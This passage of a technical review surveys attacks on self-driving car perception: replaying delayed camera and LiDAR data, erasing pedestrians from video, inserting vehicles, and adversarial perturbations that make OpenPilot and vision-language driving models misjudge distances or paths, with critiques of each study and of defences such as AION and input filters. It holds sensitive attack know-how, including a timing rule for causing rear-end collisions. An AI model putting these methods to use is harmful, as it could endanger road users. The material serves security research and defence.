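DejaVu's best-known result, a fall of up to 88.5% in car detection, comes from delaying the LiDAR. The camera results are much more mixed.

Shahriar and colleagues ran open-loop tests on two public driving datasets. KITTI, recorded in Karlsruhe, has data from a forward-facing camera and a LiDAR, both at about 10 frames a second. NuScenes, recorded in Boston and Singapore, has data from six cameras and a LiDAR. They delayed the camera data, the LiDAR data or both by up to five frames and fed the result to two detectors, MVXNet and BEVFusion, and a tracker, MMF-JDT.

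The table gives scores out of 100 for detecting and tracking cars, taken from *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, the October 2025 version of the same paper by Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues. The detector scores are average precision. The tracker's score falls with each missed car, false detection and mix-up between two cars.

| Software and data | Delay | No attack | Camera late | LiDAR late |
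|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVXNet, KITTI | One frame | 84.1 | 84.1 | 9.7 |
| BEVFusion, nuScenes | One frame | 88.8 | 82.2 | 30.5 |
| MMF-JDT, KITTI | Three frames | 82.1 | 22.1 | 81.3 |

MVXNet's score for cars barely changed even when the camera was five frames late, which suggests that it makes little use of the camera. An attacker who replayed old video to this detector would achieve almost nothing. The tracker's score, by contrast, fell by 73% when the camera was three frames late, as in the example of the parked van, and the number of times it confused one car with another rose from 10 to 78. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that the rich texture in camera images helps a tracker tell cars apart, while a detector needs the LiDAR to locate them precisely.

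Two results call for caution. BEVFusion's scores were almost identical for delays of one frame and five frames, although the scene should have shifted much further in the longer delay. This may be due to how the test applied the delay. The tracker's score fell by only 1.4% when both sensors were five frames late, yet a car at 20 metres a second travels 10 metres in that half second. The score evidently drops when the sensors disagree but barely reflects how old the scene is. A planner could still crash into something that both sensors show in the same outdated place.

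Finkenzeller and colleagues found that delayed camera images can do more harm than the DejaVu detector results suggest. They measured the recall (the share of real objects found) of four other detectors on KITTI recordings from four traffic scenes, with delays from 0.2 to 1.6 seconds. These are the results for city traffic with a delay of 0.2 seconds.

| Detector | How it fuses the data | No delay | Camera late | LiDAR late |
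|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLOCs | Finished detections | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Frustum ConvNet | One sensor filters the other's data | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| EPNet | Extracted features | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| VirConv-L | Raw data | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

Delaying the camera was about as harmful as delaying the LiDAR for two of the four detectors. On the highway, CLOCs found 87% of objects without a delay and none when either sensor was 0.2 seconds late.

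When recall is low, many of the "missed" cars may still have been detected, but in the wrong place. Finkenzeller and colleagues count an object as found only if the detector's box and the true box share more than half of the total volume they cover. If a detector places a 4.5-metre car 1.5 metres too far forward or back, the overlap is exactly half and the car counts as missed. A car at 50 km/h moves 2.8 metres in 0.2 seconds, which is more than enough to fail this test. Recall can also overstate the detector's performance. It sometimes rose as the delay grew, because a different car had by then reached the spot where the first one had been.

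Finkenzeller and colleagues conclude that early fusion resists delays better because the model can use everything both sensors recorded. The evidence is thin, because they tested only one detector of each type and VirConv-L is several years newer than the other three. Shahriar and colleagues describe MVXNet as an early-fusion model too, but its performance collapsed when the LiDAR data was a single frame late. The individual model seems to matter at least as much as the type of fusion.

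None of these experiments covers a car with only cameras. Such a car has no LiDAR data to compare with the images, so delaying all its cameras would make its whole view of the road out of date.

### A collision in simulation

Shahriar and colleagues tested whether old data could cause a crash by running Autoware in a closed-loop simulation of Tokyo's Nishishinjuku district. They impersonated the car's three LiDAR sensors and repeatedly replaced new scans with old ones.

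In the worst case, the car failed to detect an oncoming truck at an intersection and hit it head-on. In another, it braked hard for a vehicle that had already passed. The old scans also disturbed the software's estimate of the car's position, and the car ran into the kerb.

These are individual cases, without a success rate. The attack replayed LiDAR data, and the simulated car used its only camera to read traffic lights. The simulation shows that genuine but outdated sensor data can cause a crash, but gives little evidence of how the same car would respond to old video. Shahriar and colleagues have not tried DejaVu on a physical vehicle, where irregular network delays could make the attacker's timing less precise.

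### Can the car notice that its data is late?

Shahriar and colleagues propose that carmakers have the sensor hardware sign its timestamps, number messages so that old ones can be detected, and compare several independent clocks. They also suggest checking whether the sensors agree with one another and with the car's measured motion. A car that detects a possible delay could then give the late sensor less weight, slow down or leave more space.

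The researchers have tested only the comparison between sensors. One of their detectors learned what matching camera and LiDAR data look like, then flagged short sequences that did not fit. Its score is the probability that it rates a random attacked sequence as more suspicious than a random normal one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. It scored 0.97 on KITTI and 0.99 on nuScenes when the delay was constant, and 0.92 and 0.88 when the delay varied at random.

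The team's other detector, AION, dates from 2025. *Detecting Temporal Misalignment Attacks in Multimodal Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2026) reports further tests of it. AION compares each recent camera frame with each recent LiDAR scan and looks for the sequence of pairs that match best. Normally, each frame best matches the scan with the same timestamp. If the best match is consistently an earlier or later scan, one of the sensors is probably out of sync. The check takes about 3.3 of the 50 to 100 milliseconds available per frame.

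Against seven patterns of delay, AION scored about 0.95 on average when the attacker delayed only one sensor. For attacks on both sensors, the paper's main figure is 0.92 "on most attacks", an average that leaves out two patterns. When the attacker froze both streams, AION scored 0.13 on KITTI and 0.10 on nuScenes, meaning it usually rated the attack as more normal than ordinary driving. When the attacker reversed the order of the frames in both streams, it scored about 0.5. The average across all seven patterns for attacks on both sensors is about 0.75.

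The method fails when both sensors show the same old moment, because they then agree perfectly. Engineers cannot fix this by treating perfect agreement as suspicious, because the sensors also agree perfectly when a car is waiting at an empty junction.

False alarms could be a problem even where AION scores well. A car that runs the check ten times a second runs it 36,000 times an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce 360 false alarms an hour.

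Shahriar and colleagues suggest adding motion sensors in future work, which could reveal that the car is moving while its camera picture is frozen. That should work, but a steady delay to every camera and LiDAR would be harder to catch, because on a straight road at constant speed the old data would show the same motion that wheel sensors would measure. A mismatch would appear only when the car braked, accelerated or turned.

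## Can objects be removed from or added to road video convincingly?

Object removal replaces the pixels of a real object with plausible background. To hide a pedestrian, an attacker may only need to cover them with the same patch of road, copied from a moment before they got there. This reuses a much smaller piece of old footage than a replay attack, in which an entire old scene has to pass for the present one.

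How convincing the edited video must be depends on what it has to fool. To fool a detector that examines each frame separately, the attacker only has to stop it from reporting the pedestrian. Software that follows objects over time may also react to flicker, and a person watching the video may notice that the removed pedestrian's shadow is still there.

### Removing a pedestrian in four stages

In August 2026, Hasan, Salek and colleagues at Clemson University described an attack that removes objects from video almost as fast as the video plays. *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems* targets a fixed camera at an intersection rather than a camera on a car. A roadside computer detects pedestrians in the video, and a radio unit warns approaching vehicles. The researchers assume that the attacker has broken into the computer and can change each frame before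 the detector receives it. Vehicles would then get a message that the intersection is clear.

The attacker first runs their own detector, which draws a box around each person in the frame.

For each box, the program searches backwards for the most recent frame in which no detected person overlapped that area, and copies the pixels at the same coordinates. Because the camera does not move, these pixels show the same piece of road, usually in similar light. If no earlier frame qualifies, the pedestrian stays in the picture. In the experiments the detector detected only people, so an earlier frame with a bus in that spot would count as empty, and the program would paste in part of the bus.

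The third stage hides the edges. The program replaces everything inside the box and then fades the patch out over a margin around it. Each pixel in the margin becomes a weighted average:

new value = w × patch value + (1 − w) × current value

The weight w depends on the pixel's distance d from the box and on the width p of the margin, called the padding:

w = s² × (3 − 2s), where s = 1 − d/p

For a pixel 2 pixels outside the box, with a padding of 10, s is 0.8 and the weight w is 0.64 × 1.4 = 0.896. If the patch has a brightness of 120 there and the current frame has 100, the new value is 0.896 × 120 + 0.104 × 100, or about 118. The weight falls from 1 at the box to 0 at the outer edge of the margin, changing slowly at both ends to avoid a visible line. The formula needs patch values outside the box, but Hasan and colleagues define the patch as exactly the size of the box, so the margin presumably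 comes from the earlier frame too. The program tries several padding widths and keeps the one that leaves the smallest difference across the edge of the box.

Finally, the program writes the blended area back into the frame and repeats the process for the next person. The finished frame then goes to the roadside system's detector.

### How well did the Clemson attack work?

Hasan and colleagues sampled one frame every two seconds from 28 daytime videos of the intersection, which gave them 191 frames of 1920 by 1080 pixels. They made a second set by shrinking these frames to 1280 by 720. They ran the attack on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor, with two detectors. YOLO26 finds objects in a single pass, while Faster R-CNN first proposes regions and then classifies them.

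A frame counted as a success only if the detector no longer found any pedestrian in it.

| Detector | Resolution | Fall in number of detections | Attack success rate by frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO26 | 1280 × 720 | 97.59% | 94.48% |
| YOLO26 | 1920 × 1080 | 91.21% | 88.96% |
| Faster R-CNN | Both | About 87% | 70.55% to 74.69% |

The attack did worse at the higher resolution partly because YOLO26 detected more pedestrians, and some of them had no clean patch behind them.

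The success rates leave out frames in which the detector found nobody before the attack and frames for which there was no clean patch. The YOLO26 percentages match 154 and 145 successes out of 163 frames, so the researchers probably excluded 28 of the 191. These may have been the first frames of the 28 videos, which have no earlier frame to copy from. If the excluded frames counted as failures, the best rate would drop from 94% to 81%. That would be harsh, since an attacker with lasting access to the camera could collect empty views beforehand, though older views would match the current light less well.

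More importantly, Faster R-CNN seems to have been used both to pick the targets and to score the result. Many of the "pedestrians" it found were false alarms. If it misclassified a signpost as a person, for example, the attack pasted an earlier picture of the signpost over the signpost, and Faster R-CNN detected a person again. Such cases would have lowered the score mainly when Faster R-CNN was also used for scoring, so its lower rates probably understate how often the attack hid real people.

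YOLO26 was used both to locate the people to remove and to score the removal, which makes the result look better. The 94.48% measures how often YOLO26 stopped detecting people it had originally detected. A pedestrian it missed at first would stay in the frame, and a different detector in the roadside system might find them. The researchers could have tested this by locating people with one detector and scoring the result with another.

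Their evidence on picture quality is weaker than it looks. They used the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels, to measure how closely the altered frames matched the originals. With YOLO26, whole frames scored about 40.2 decibels, a typical difference of only 2.5 brightness levels out of 255. Inside the boxes, the score was about 15.6 decibels, or 42 levels. Together, the two figures imply that the boxes covered roughly 0.35% of the frame. The high overall score therefore mainly reflects how small the pedestrians were, and a plain grey rectangle over each of them might have scored almost as well. The team did not test whether people could spot the edits, although three pretrained forensic programs did little better than guessing.

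The attack took 74 to 172 milliseconds per frame on average, depending on the detector and resolution. With YOLO26, it spent about half the time finding people and half replacing them. Hasan and colleagues call 100 to 200 milliseconds "near real time" because the standard for vehicle safety messages allows a delay of 100 milliseconds. But even the fastest version could not keep up with a camera running at 30 frames a second. The measured time covers only loading and editing stored frames. On the BMW test bench of Yeo and colleagues, extracting, decompressing and recompressing a frame took about 87 milliseconds in addition to the edit.

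The test could not reveal flicker because the sampled frames were two seconds apart. The program chooses each patch separately, so the patches that hide a walking pedestrian may come from different earlier moments. A passing cloud or moving shadow could then make the patched area change brightness from one frame to the next.

### Why does a moving car break this method?

Hasan and colleagues state that their method assumes a nearly constant viewpoint, but in video from a moving car, the same pixel coordinates soon show a different place.

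Suppose a car travels at 50 km/h towards a pedestrian 20 metres ahead, with a wall 60 metres ahead. Half a second later, the car has moved 6.9 metres. The pavement at the pedestrian's feet appears 53% larger, but the wall appears only 13% larger. To cover the pedestrian with half-second-old footage, an attacker would have to enlarge the lower part of the patch, which shows the pavement, more than the upper part, which shows the wall, and also shift the two parts by different amounts. This difference in apparent movement between near and far objects is called parallax. To correct for it, the attacker needs to know the distance to everything in the patch.

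An attacker removing a pedestrian from the video can copy the road behind them from earlier frames if the pedestrian walked in from the side. But if the pedestrian has been standing in the car's path since coming into view, the camera may never have recorded what is directly behind them, and the attacker then has to invent it.

Convincing edits are also harder when a car has several cameras with overlapping views. Two cameras may see the same pedestrian from slightly different angles, so the attacker must remove the pedestrian from both images at once and fill the gaps with matching backgrounds.

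Engineers worked on removing objects from road video years ago because they wanted empty streets for driving simulators. In *AutoRemover*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019) named two obstacles, the large movement of the camera and the shadows that removed objects leave behind. They trained a neural network to find shadows and used 3D data to work out how each frame relates to the others. Their method reduced the error by more than 19% compared with earlier methods. *DVI* (2020) describes a related method that uses depth data to fill the gap left by a removed object and works on any video for which such data exist.

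### Inventing the missing background

Video inpainting fills a gap in a video with plausible content. The best current methods use diffusion models, which generate a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. They can fill in background that the camera never saw, but most are slow and need the whole clip, including later frames, before they start.

*StreamErase* (Dong, Tu and colleagues, October 2026) removes the second limit and much of the first. The team first trained a large model that processes the whole clip and takes about 50 denoising steps, then trained a faster model to imitate it using only the current and earlier frames and a single step. The delay before the first result fell from 130 seconds to 0.87 seconds. On one Nvidia H200, a newer data-centre processor, the fast model erased objects from 832 by 480 pixel video at 26 frames a second. The older video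 methods in the same comparison ran at 0.6 to 5.4 frames a second.

The frame rate is high enough for many cameras, but the delay is a problem for an attacker. At 50 km/h, a car travels 12 metres during the 0.87-second delay. If the attacker sent every frame through the eraser, the pedestrian would vanish, but the rest of the scene would appear as it did 12 metres earlier. This would cause the same errors in distance as a delayed camera stream. The eraser also needs a mask, an outline that marks the object in each frame, which a person or a program has to supply.

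To keep its output stable, the fast model uses information from the start of the video as a fixed reference. Dong and colleagues found that without this reference, picture quality drifted over five times as much in long videos. In their tests on 30-second clips, the model's quality hardly fell. But they used general video, and a car leaves its starting scene within seconds, so the reference may help less on the road. They also report that two earlier erasers tended to produce flicker and blur when the camera or the objects moved a lot. They say the new model avoids this, but their evidence is a set of example pictures.

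Removing an object from a video often leaves traces, even when the result looks clean. For *BeyondMasks*, Ekin, Sanli and colleagues (2026) built 180 pairs of videos showing the same scene with and without an object, so that they could compare each edited video with the true empty scene. They made half of the pairs with a video generator and filmed the other half from a tripod. A vision-language model, which can interpret both images and text, then scored ten removal methods on whether the object was gone and whether its effects were gone too.

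The methods were better at removing objects than at removing the objects' effects. In videos with shadows, the six best methods averaged 3.50 for removing the object but only 2.52 for removing its effects. They did even worse with steam and with physical traces such as footprints. Conventional measures of picture quality did not reflect this weakness. DiffuEraser had the best PSNR of the ten methods, but three others were better at removing an object's effects. The model's scores for these effects agreed with human ratings almost as well as the human raters agreed with one another.

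The Clemson attack is likely to leave part of a removed pedestrian's shadow in the video, because it replaces only the box around the pedestrian and a narrow margin, while a low sun can cast a shadow several metres long. A detector trained to find pedestrians may not react to a shadow alone. A person, or a program that checks whether the scene is physically plausible, is more likely to notice it.

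### Placing new objects in driving video

To add a car to a driving video, the editor has to show it at the right size and angle in every frame, with suitable light, reflections and a shadow. Two systems from December 2025 do this by first building a 3D model of the scene.

Both use Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many soft, coloured blobs in 3D space. Once a computer has calculated the blobs from a recording, it can draw the scene from nearby viewpoints, with or without a particular vehicle.

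*Mirage* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) starts with a video in which a 3D model of a car is in the right place but looks pasted on, because it has no proper shadow and its lighting does not match the street. A video diffusion model then corrects the car's appearance in a single step. To train the diffusion model, the researchers replaced a real car with a 3D copy in each of 3,550 clips derived from real driving recordings, and had the model reconstruct the original clips.

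Two features keep the inserted car stable from frame to frame. Its position comes from the 3D scene, so its size and angle change correctly as the camera moves. The diffusion model also processes several frames together, which stops the paint colour and reflections from changing arbitrarily between frames. However, the model compresses the video and loses fine detail. Passing detail directly from the model's input stage to its output stage let information from neighbouring frames leak in, which caused ghosting and flicker. The team solved this by extracting detail from each frame separately and adding it only at stages where the model's data line up one-to-one with the output frames.

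Mirage's result looks better than the rough insertion but is less steady from frame to frame. In the area around the inserted car, Mirage scored 17.4 decibels for similarity to the real video, compared with 14.9 for the rough version and 16.2 for R3D2, an earlier system that edits each frame separately. To measure steadiness, Wang and colleagues shifted each frame according to the real video's motion and compared it with the next. Over the full picture, the error was 7.4 for the rough version, 10.0 for Mirage and 11.3 for R3D2. The rough version's lower error contradicts their claim that Mirage beats both on every full-picture measure. The step that improves the lighting seems to add small changes between frames that simple 3D drawing does not.

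*LangDriveCTRL* (He, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2025) lets a user edit a recording with a written instruction, such as to remove the blue sedan in front. The software divides the recording into a fixed background and separate moving objects, each with its own path. A language model identifies the object in the instruction. To remove that object, the software deletes the blobs that represent it. To insert a vehicle, it generates a 3D model from the description, adjusts the model's size and direction, and gives it a path through traffic. A replacement vehicle follows the path of the one it replaces.

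A diffusion model then makes the video look realistic, but it can alter the requested edit. In one case it removed the roof light from an inserted taxi. The system therefore includes a reviewing program that compares the video before and after this step. If the vehicle has changed or looks unnatural, the program repeats the step with new settings. In a test of insertions and replacements, the share of edits that matched the instruction fell from 88% to 65% after one pass of the diffusion model and rose to 85% with the reviewing program.

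GPT-4o judged whether the complete system had removed, inserted or replaced the right object across 30 scenes, and the system scored 82.19%. The two rival systems scored 46% and 42%, and two other AI judges gave similar results. The diffusion step slightly reduced geometric consistency between frames, from 74.1 to 72.6, and shifted some lane markings. He and colleagues used only the front camera and chose scenes with few pedestrians, so we can learn little from their results about removing a pedestrian, the edit that would matter most to an attacker.

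A third system, Dream4Drive, edits the views from six cameras at once (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks*). It places a 3D object in the scene and uses each camera's known position to draw the object as that camera would see it. Maps of depth, surface direction and edges keep the background in place, and the model shares information between the views so that they match.

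Zeng and colleagues also used their system to recreate a whole set of driving recordings, then tested the generated videos with a detector that other researchers had trained on real pictures. The detector's overall score was 82% of its score on the real recordings, and its average precision fell by about a third, from 36.1 to 24.4. Their system had the best picture-quality scores of the eleven compared, so a video can score well on picture quality and still be harder for a detector to interpret.

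### What would a live attacker still lack?

These three editors are meant to produce training and test data, especially for rare and dangerous situations that are hard to film. That purpose doesn't require them to work during a drive. Zeng and colleagues mention malicious use as a risk.

| Work | Edit | Reported speed | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | Removes people from fixed-camera video | 0.074 to 0.172 seconds per frame | An earlier empty view of the same spot |
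| Dong and colleagues | Removes objects from general video | 26 frames a second, 0.87 seconds late | A mask of the object in each frame |
| Wang and colleagues | Inserts vehicles | 4.5 frames a second | A 3D scene and a rough insertion |
| He and colleagues | Removes, inserts and replaces vehicles | 17.1 minutes for 8 seconds of video | About 2 hours of 3D reconstruction, a map and the path of every object |
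| Zeng and colleagues | Inserts objects in six camera views | About 40 seconds for 33 frames | A 3D object, its position in each frame and camera calibration |

All five teams worked with stored video, and none put its edits into the live camera stream of a moving car.

Speed is the most obvious obstacle. LangDriveCTRL takes about 128 times a clip's length to edit it, not counting the 3D reconstruction. An attacker who knew the victim's route could reconstruct a crossing in advance, but would still have to draw the edited scene from the car's exact position. LangDriveCTRL's simple drawing step alone takes half a minute for 80 frames, and Mirage's finishing step takes 0.22 seconds per frame. These times will probably fall quickly, as the drop from 130 seconds to less than one in Dong and colleagues' work suggests. Even so, the attacker would need a powerful processor in the car or a very fast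 connection to one elsewhere.

Some of the other requirements may be easier to meet than they look if the attacker controls the driving computer, because the attacker could then take object positions, distances and the camera calibration from the car's own perception system. An attacker with access only to the camera cable would have to calculate all of this separately.

The 3D editors also rely on the whole recording. They can fill in the road behind a van with what the camera saw after passing it, which a live attacker cannot do. The path of the car carrying the camera is also already fixed in a recording. In a live attack, if a driver assistance system brakes for an inserted car, every later frame has to show the inserted car from a position that the attacker could not know beforehand.

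## When is a change too small to notice enough to fool the software?

A perturbation changes a car's pixels by only a few brightness levels, so a person still sees an ordinary car while the software misjudges it. The attacker doesn't have to paint a believable road over the car, as they would to remove it from the video. When Zhou and colleagues perturbed video from a moving car, OpenPilot's model placed the car ahead an average of 15.3 metres further away than in the unaltered video.

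### How tiny changes add up

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 brightness values, which software usually scales to run from 0 to 1. A very simple model multiplies each value x by a weight w and adds the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose the weights have an average size of 0.01, some positive and some negative. The attacker changes every value by 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary digital picture can record, going up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. Every change then pushes the score in the same direction, by a total of

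150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

If the score is the log-odds that a pedestrian is present, a score of 3 means a probability of 95%. Lowering the score by 5.9 reduces the probability to 5%.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If all the weights were 0.01 in size, random changes would typically move the score by about 0.015, almost 400 times less than calculated changes would. A model can therefore cope well with ordinary camera noise and still fail on noise calculated to fool it.

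For small enough changes to its input, a neural network behaves roughly like a weighted sum, with the gradient in place of the weights. The gradient gives how fast the output changes as each brightness value rises.

### One step or many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which dates from 2014, applies this idea in a single step:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x is the original picture, x′ the altered one and y the correct answer. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture. The sign function reduces each value in the gradient to its direction (+1, −1 or 0), and ε is the largest change the attacker allows.

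The gradient is only accurate close to the original picture, so one large step may miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each:

δₜ₊₁ = clip(δₜ + α × sign(∇L(x + δₜ, y)))

In this formula, δₜ is the total change after t steps, ∇L is the gradient with respect to that change, and α is the step size. The clip function sets any value below −ε to −ε and any value above ε to ε. With an ε of 8/255 and an α of 2/255, a pixel value of 100 can rise by 2 at each step until it reaches 108, or fall back if the gradient changes direction.

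The attacker can replace L with any goal that has a usable gradient, such as a larger estimated distance to the car ahead.

### What does video add?

An attacker altering a live camera stream does not have each frame in advance and must finish changing it before the model reads it. At 20 frames a second, that leaves at most 50 milliseconds per frame.

An early approach was to calculate the change beforehand. In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* (2018), Li, Song and colleagues trained a network to produce a universal perturbation, a single pattern that works on pictures the attacker has not yet seen. They knew everything about the target, a classifier called C3D that recognises human actions in 16-frame clips.

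The attacker cannot know at which frame the classifier will start a clip. When Li and colleagues used a standard method to attack overlapping clips, the pattern it calculated for a frame depended heavily on the frame's position in the clip. If the same frame was fifth in one clip and ninth in another, the correlation between its two patterns was only 0.39. The researchers therefore trained a repeating 16-frame pattern to work from any starting point. They also trained it to make the classifier mislabel only one chosen action, because a system that suddenly mislabelled everything would attract attention.

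The attack was tested on recordings of everyday actions and hand gestures, and it counted as a success if the classifier's label changed. The classifier mislabelled the action chosen for attack more than 80% of the time and still recognised most others. A simpler version of the attack, with the same pattern on every frame, worked on some videos. Against a cruise control system, the perturbation also has to follow a car as its size and position in the picture change.

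### Making the car ahead seem further away

Zhou and colleagues' main attack recalculates the perturbation for each new frame. Their program finds the car ahead and, only within a box around it, changes the pixels that most affect OpenPilot's distance estimate to make the estimated gap larger. OpenPilot then accelerates towards the car because it overestimates the distance.

To meet the 50-millisecond limit, the program reuses the previous frame's pattern, moving it with the car and extending it as the car grows in the picture. The calculation therefore continues across the whole video. Locating the car took about 10 milliseconds on the device that runs OpenPilot.

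The program also times its attack using the headway time, which is the distance to the car ahead divided by the attacked car's own speed. It attacks when the headway time falls below a safe limit of two to three seconds and the attacked car is faster than the one ahead. At 60 mph, two seconds is a gap of 54 metres. When the researchers chose the attack's start and duration at random instead, the success rate fell from 100% to 3.5%.

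An attack counted as successful if the car hit the one ahead or the gap reached zero. The table compares the paper's method with random pixel changes and with Auto-PGD, an advanced form of PGD, in 1,000 simulations each. All three used the same timing rule. The last two columns show results with a simulated driver and limits on the car's commands.

| Method | No safety interventions | Emergency braking off, or using the altered camera | Emergency braking with its own camera |
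|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Auto-PGD | 53.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Zhou and colleagues' method | 100% | 82.6% | 48.7% |

Auto-PGD did worse mainly because it had time for only five steps per frame.

The 82.6% depends on a simulated driver who has the same 2.5-second reaction time as in the replay test and regards the gap as unsafe only when it is about a car's length. Someone watching the road would probably brake much earlier. The 48.7% is more surprising, because an independent camera still shows the true gap. Emergency braking started in all of these runs, but often too late, which the researchers attribute to the gradual change in the car's speed. The same simulated brakes had prevented every collision in calibration tests at up to 58 km/h, but the attack scenarios began at 97 km/h. Another braking system might do much better.

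The largest change was 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 4 of 255 brightness levels. The researchers asked 30 people in a parked car to watch altered recordings on the OpenPilot screen. At the strength used in the main tests, none said the video would make them take over. Fewer than 20% said so when they examined enlarged still frames, while more than 75% said they would take over if they saw random noise. But a sensitive enough monitor would catch the attack. When the simulated driver reacted to an average change of 1% in the altered area, the attack's success rate fell to 20.4%, and at 0.5% it fell to zero.

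Even for an attacker with deep access, altering the camera image can work better than overwriting a driving command. Zhou and colleagues ran a comparison attack that overwrote the acceleration command. With emergency braking off, it succeeded in 81.9% of runs, about as often as the perturbation. With emergency braking on and using the same camera as the cruise control, the command attack succeeded in only 20.3%, because the braking system still received an accurate image. The perturbation misled both systems and still succeeded in 82.6%.

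### Attacks on end-to-end driving models

An attacker can target the distance estimate that OpenPilot produces, but in many end-to-end systems the attacker has to target the planned path instead.

*Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) attacks four planners that choose from a fixed list of up to 16,384 possible paths. A neural network scores each path from the camera pictures, and the planner takes the one with the highest score. The best scores are often close together, so a small change to the pictures can give a dangerous path the highest score. The attack, DERAIL, uses PGD with a goal that rewards driving straight ahead regardless of traffic, drifting towards the edge of the road and braking abruptly.

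The attack led to collision rates of 25.8% to 50.7% when the attacker had full knowledge of each planner and altered only the front camera's image, by at most 8/255. Generic attacks did less damage, including one that used the same procedure and limit but had a different goal. Two of the planners score each path for collision risk, but they calculate that score from the same altered image. None of the four planners checks the path it has chosen against the geometry of the scene, which Bouzidi and colleagues regard as the underlying weakness.

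The calculation takes one to two seconds, so the attack is currently too slow for live video. The test was also open-loop, scoring planned paths against recorded traffic.

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reports closed-loop tests of three attacks in which the attacker had no access to the target models. One attack changes the image by at most 4 or 8 brightness levels, calculated on a substitute model, to make software detect objects that don't exist. Across all three attacks, driving scores, which combine the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic offences, fell by up to 99%. But the other two attacks imitate blur and electromagnetic interference, which can be easy to see. The tests used a single simulated route of 1,130 metres.

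### Redrawing the whole picture

PGD often leaves a fine grain that people can see, especially at higher strengths. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having an image generator redraw the frame.

Flow matching trains a network to turn random noise into a picture by learning which way to move from one to the other. The attack, AFM, compresses the real frame and works backwards to the noise that the generator would have turned into it. It then slightly alters both the noise and the direction of movement, and generates the frame again in one step. AFM repeats this 50 times, each time adjusting the alterations to make the driving model's internal description of the scene less like the original. It gives extra weight to the road and to areas that strongly influence the model.

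The researchers tested AFM on two driving models. TransFuser combines camera and LiDAR data, while SimLingo is a vision-language-action model, which uses a language model to turn images and instructions into driving. They counted an attack as successful if the planned path led to a collision, left the road or strayed too far from the lane. Attacks on SimLingo succeeded 87.1% of the time by day and 86.0% by night. On TransFuser, the success rate was 69.4% in complex traffic and 88.2% on ordinary highways.

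PGD succeeded more often on TransFuser, at 85.0% and 92.0%, but its changes were easier to see. Its images scored about 0.73 for structural similarity, where 1 means identical, while AFM's scored about 0.88. AFM's images scored 0.96 on SimLingo by day.

Zeng, He and colleagues call this a grey-box attack because it needs gradients only from the part of the model that interprets the picture (its Transformer backbone), but that is still a lot to know about a commercial car. Their transfer tests only weakly support their claim that knowing the target contains a Transformer is nearly enough. Pictures calculated on SimLingo fooled TransFuser in 12.8% of cases. Pictures calculated on TransFuser fooled SimLingo in 46.7% of cases, slightly below the 47.2% that plain FGSM achieved.

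In closed-loop tests on ten simulated routes, the researchers altered only one frame in ten. SimLingo completed 100% of the routes without an attack and 17.3% on average with one, often leaving the road. A low completion rate alone does not show dangerous driving, as another attack in the same comparison reduced the rate to zero by keeping the car from getting going.

Each AFM frame takes about 6.7 seconds to make. Zeng, He and colleagues suggest inserting one only at a critical moment, such as just before a junction. This reduces the number of frames but not the delay for each one. A car at 50 km/h would travel about 93 metres in that time, so the altered frame would show an outdated scene.

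### Does a different description mean different driving?

Vision-language models answer in words, so researchers often measure an attack by its effect on the text. In *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models*, Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali (2026) attacked three models without access to them by computing the changes on substitute models. Their method first alters objects in selected frames, then alters moving areas to disrupt the connection between consecutive frames.

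On 800 driving videos, the attack succeeded against Video-LLaVA in 71% of cases, against Qwen2.5-VL in 84.2% and against Dolphins, a model trained for driving, in 46.2%. An attack counted as successful if the descriptions before and after it shared less than half of their combined vocabulary. A harmless rewording can meet this test, since "The car slows for a pedestrian" and "The vehicle brakes because someone is crossing" share only one of their twelve distinct words. The lower rate for Dolphins may partly reflect repeated use of the same driving phrases, although Bin Jahlan and colleagues interpret it as a sign of greater resistance.

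The claim that people would not notice the changes is also doubtful. The attack allowed changes of up to 32/255 in the first stage and 16/255 in the second, and structural similarity fell to about 0.8.

A change in a model's written explanation can still be a warning sign. *Lost in Fog* (2026) reports 15,968 tests of Alpamayo R1, which produces a planned path and an explanation. When a disturbance changed the explanation, the path shifted by 21.8 metres on average, compared with 4.1 metres when the explanation stayed the same. These disturbances were not designed to fool the model. *When and How Severely* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026), which tested the same model on the same number of clips, lists random noise, changes in exposure and fog as disturbances.

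*Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) provides more direct evidence from closed-loop tests of LMDrive, a vision-language driving model, in CARLA. The attack lowered LMDrive's driving score by 18.9% on average, compared with 6.8% for other methods. The attack did affect driving, but much less than the success rates for changed descriptions might suggest.

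### Can a filter remove the perturbation?

Input filters are meant to destroy the attacker's pattern by altering every frame before the model processes it. JPEG compression discards fine detail, bit-depth reduction rounds brightness to fewer levels, and median smoothing replaces each pixel with the middle value of its surroundings.

Zhou and colleagues tested these three filters and added random noise as a fourth. JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction weakened the attack at some settings, but those settings also made OpenPilot cause hazards without an attack. At the settings where it drove safely without an attack, the attack succeeded every time. Smoothing and noise did not reduce the attack's success at any setting, and they also caused hazards themselves.

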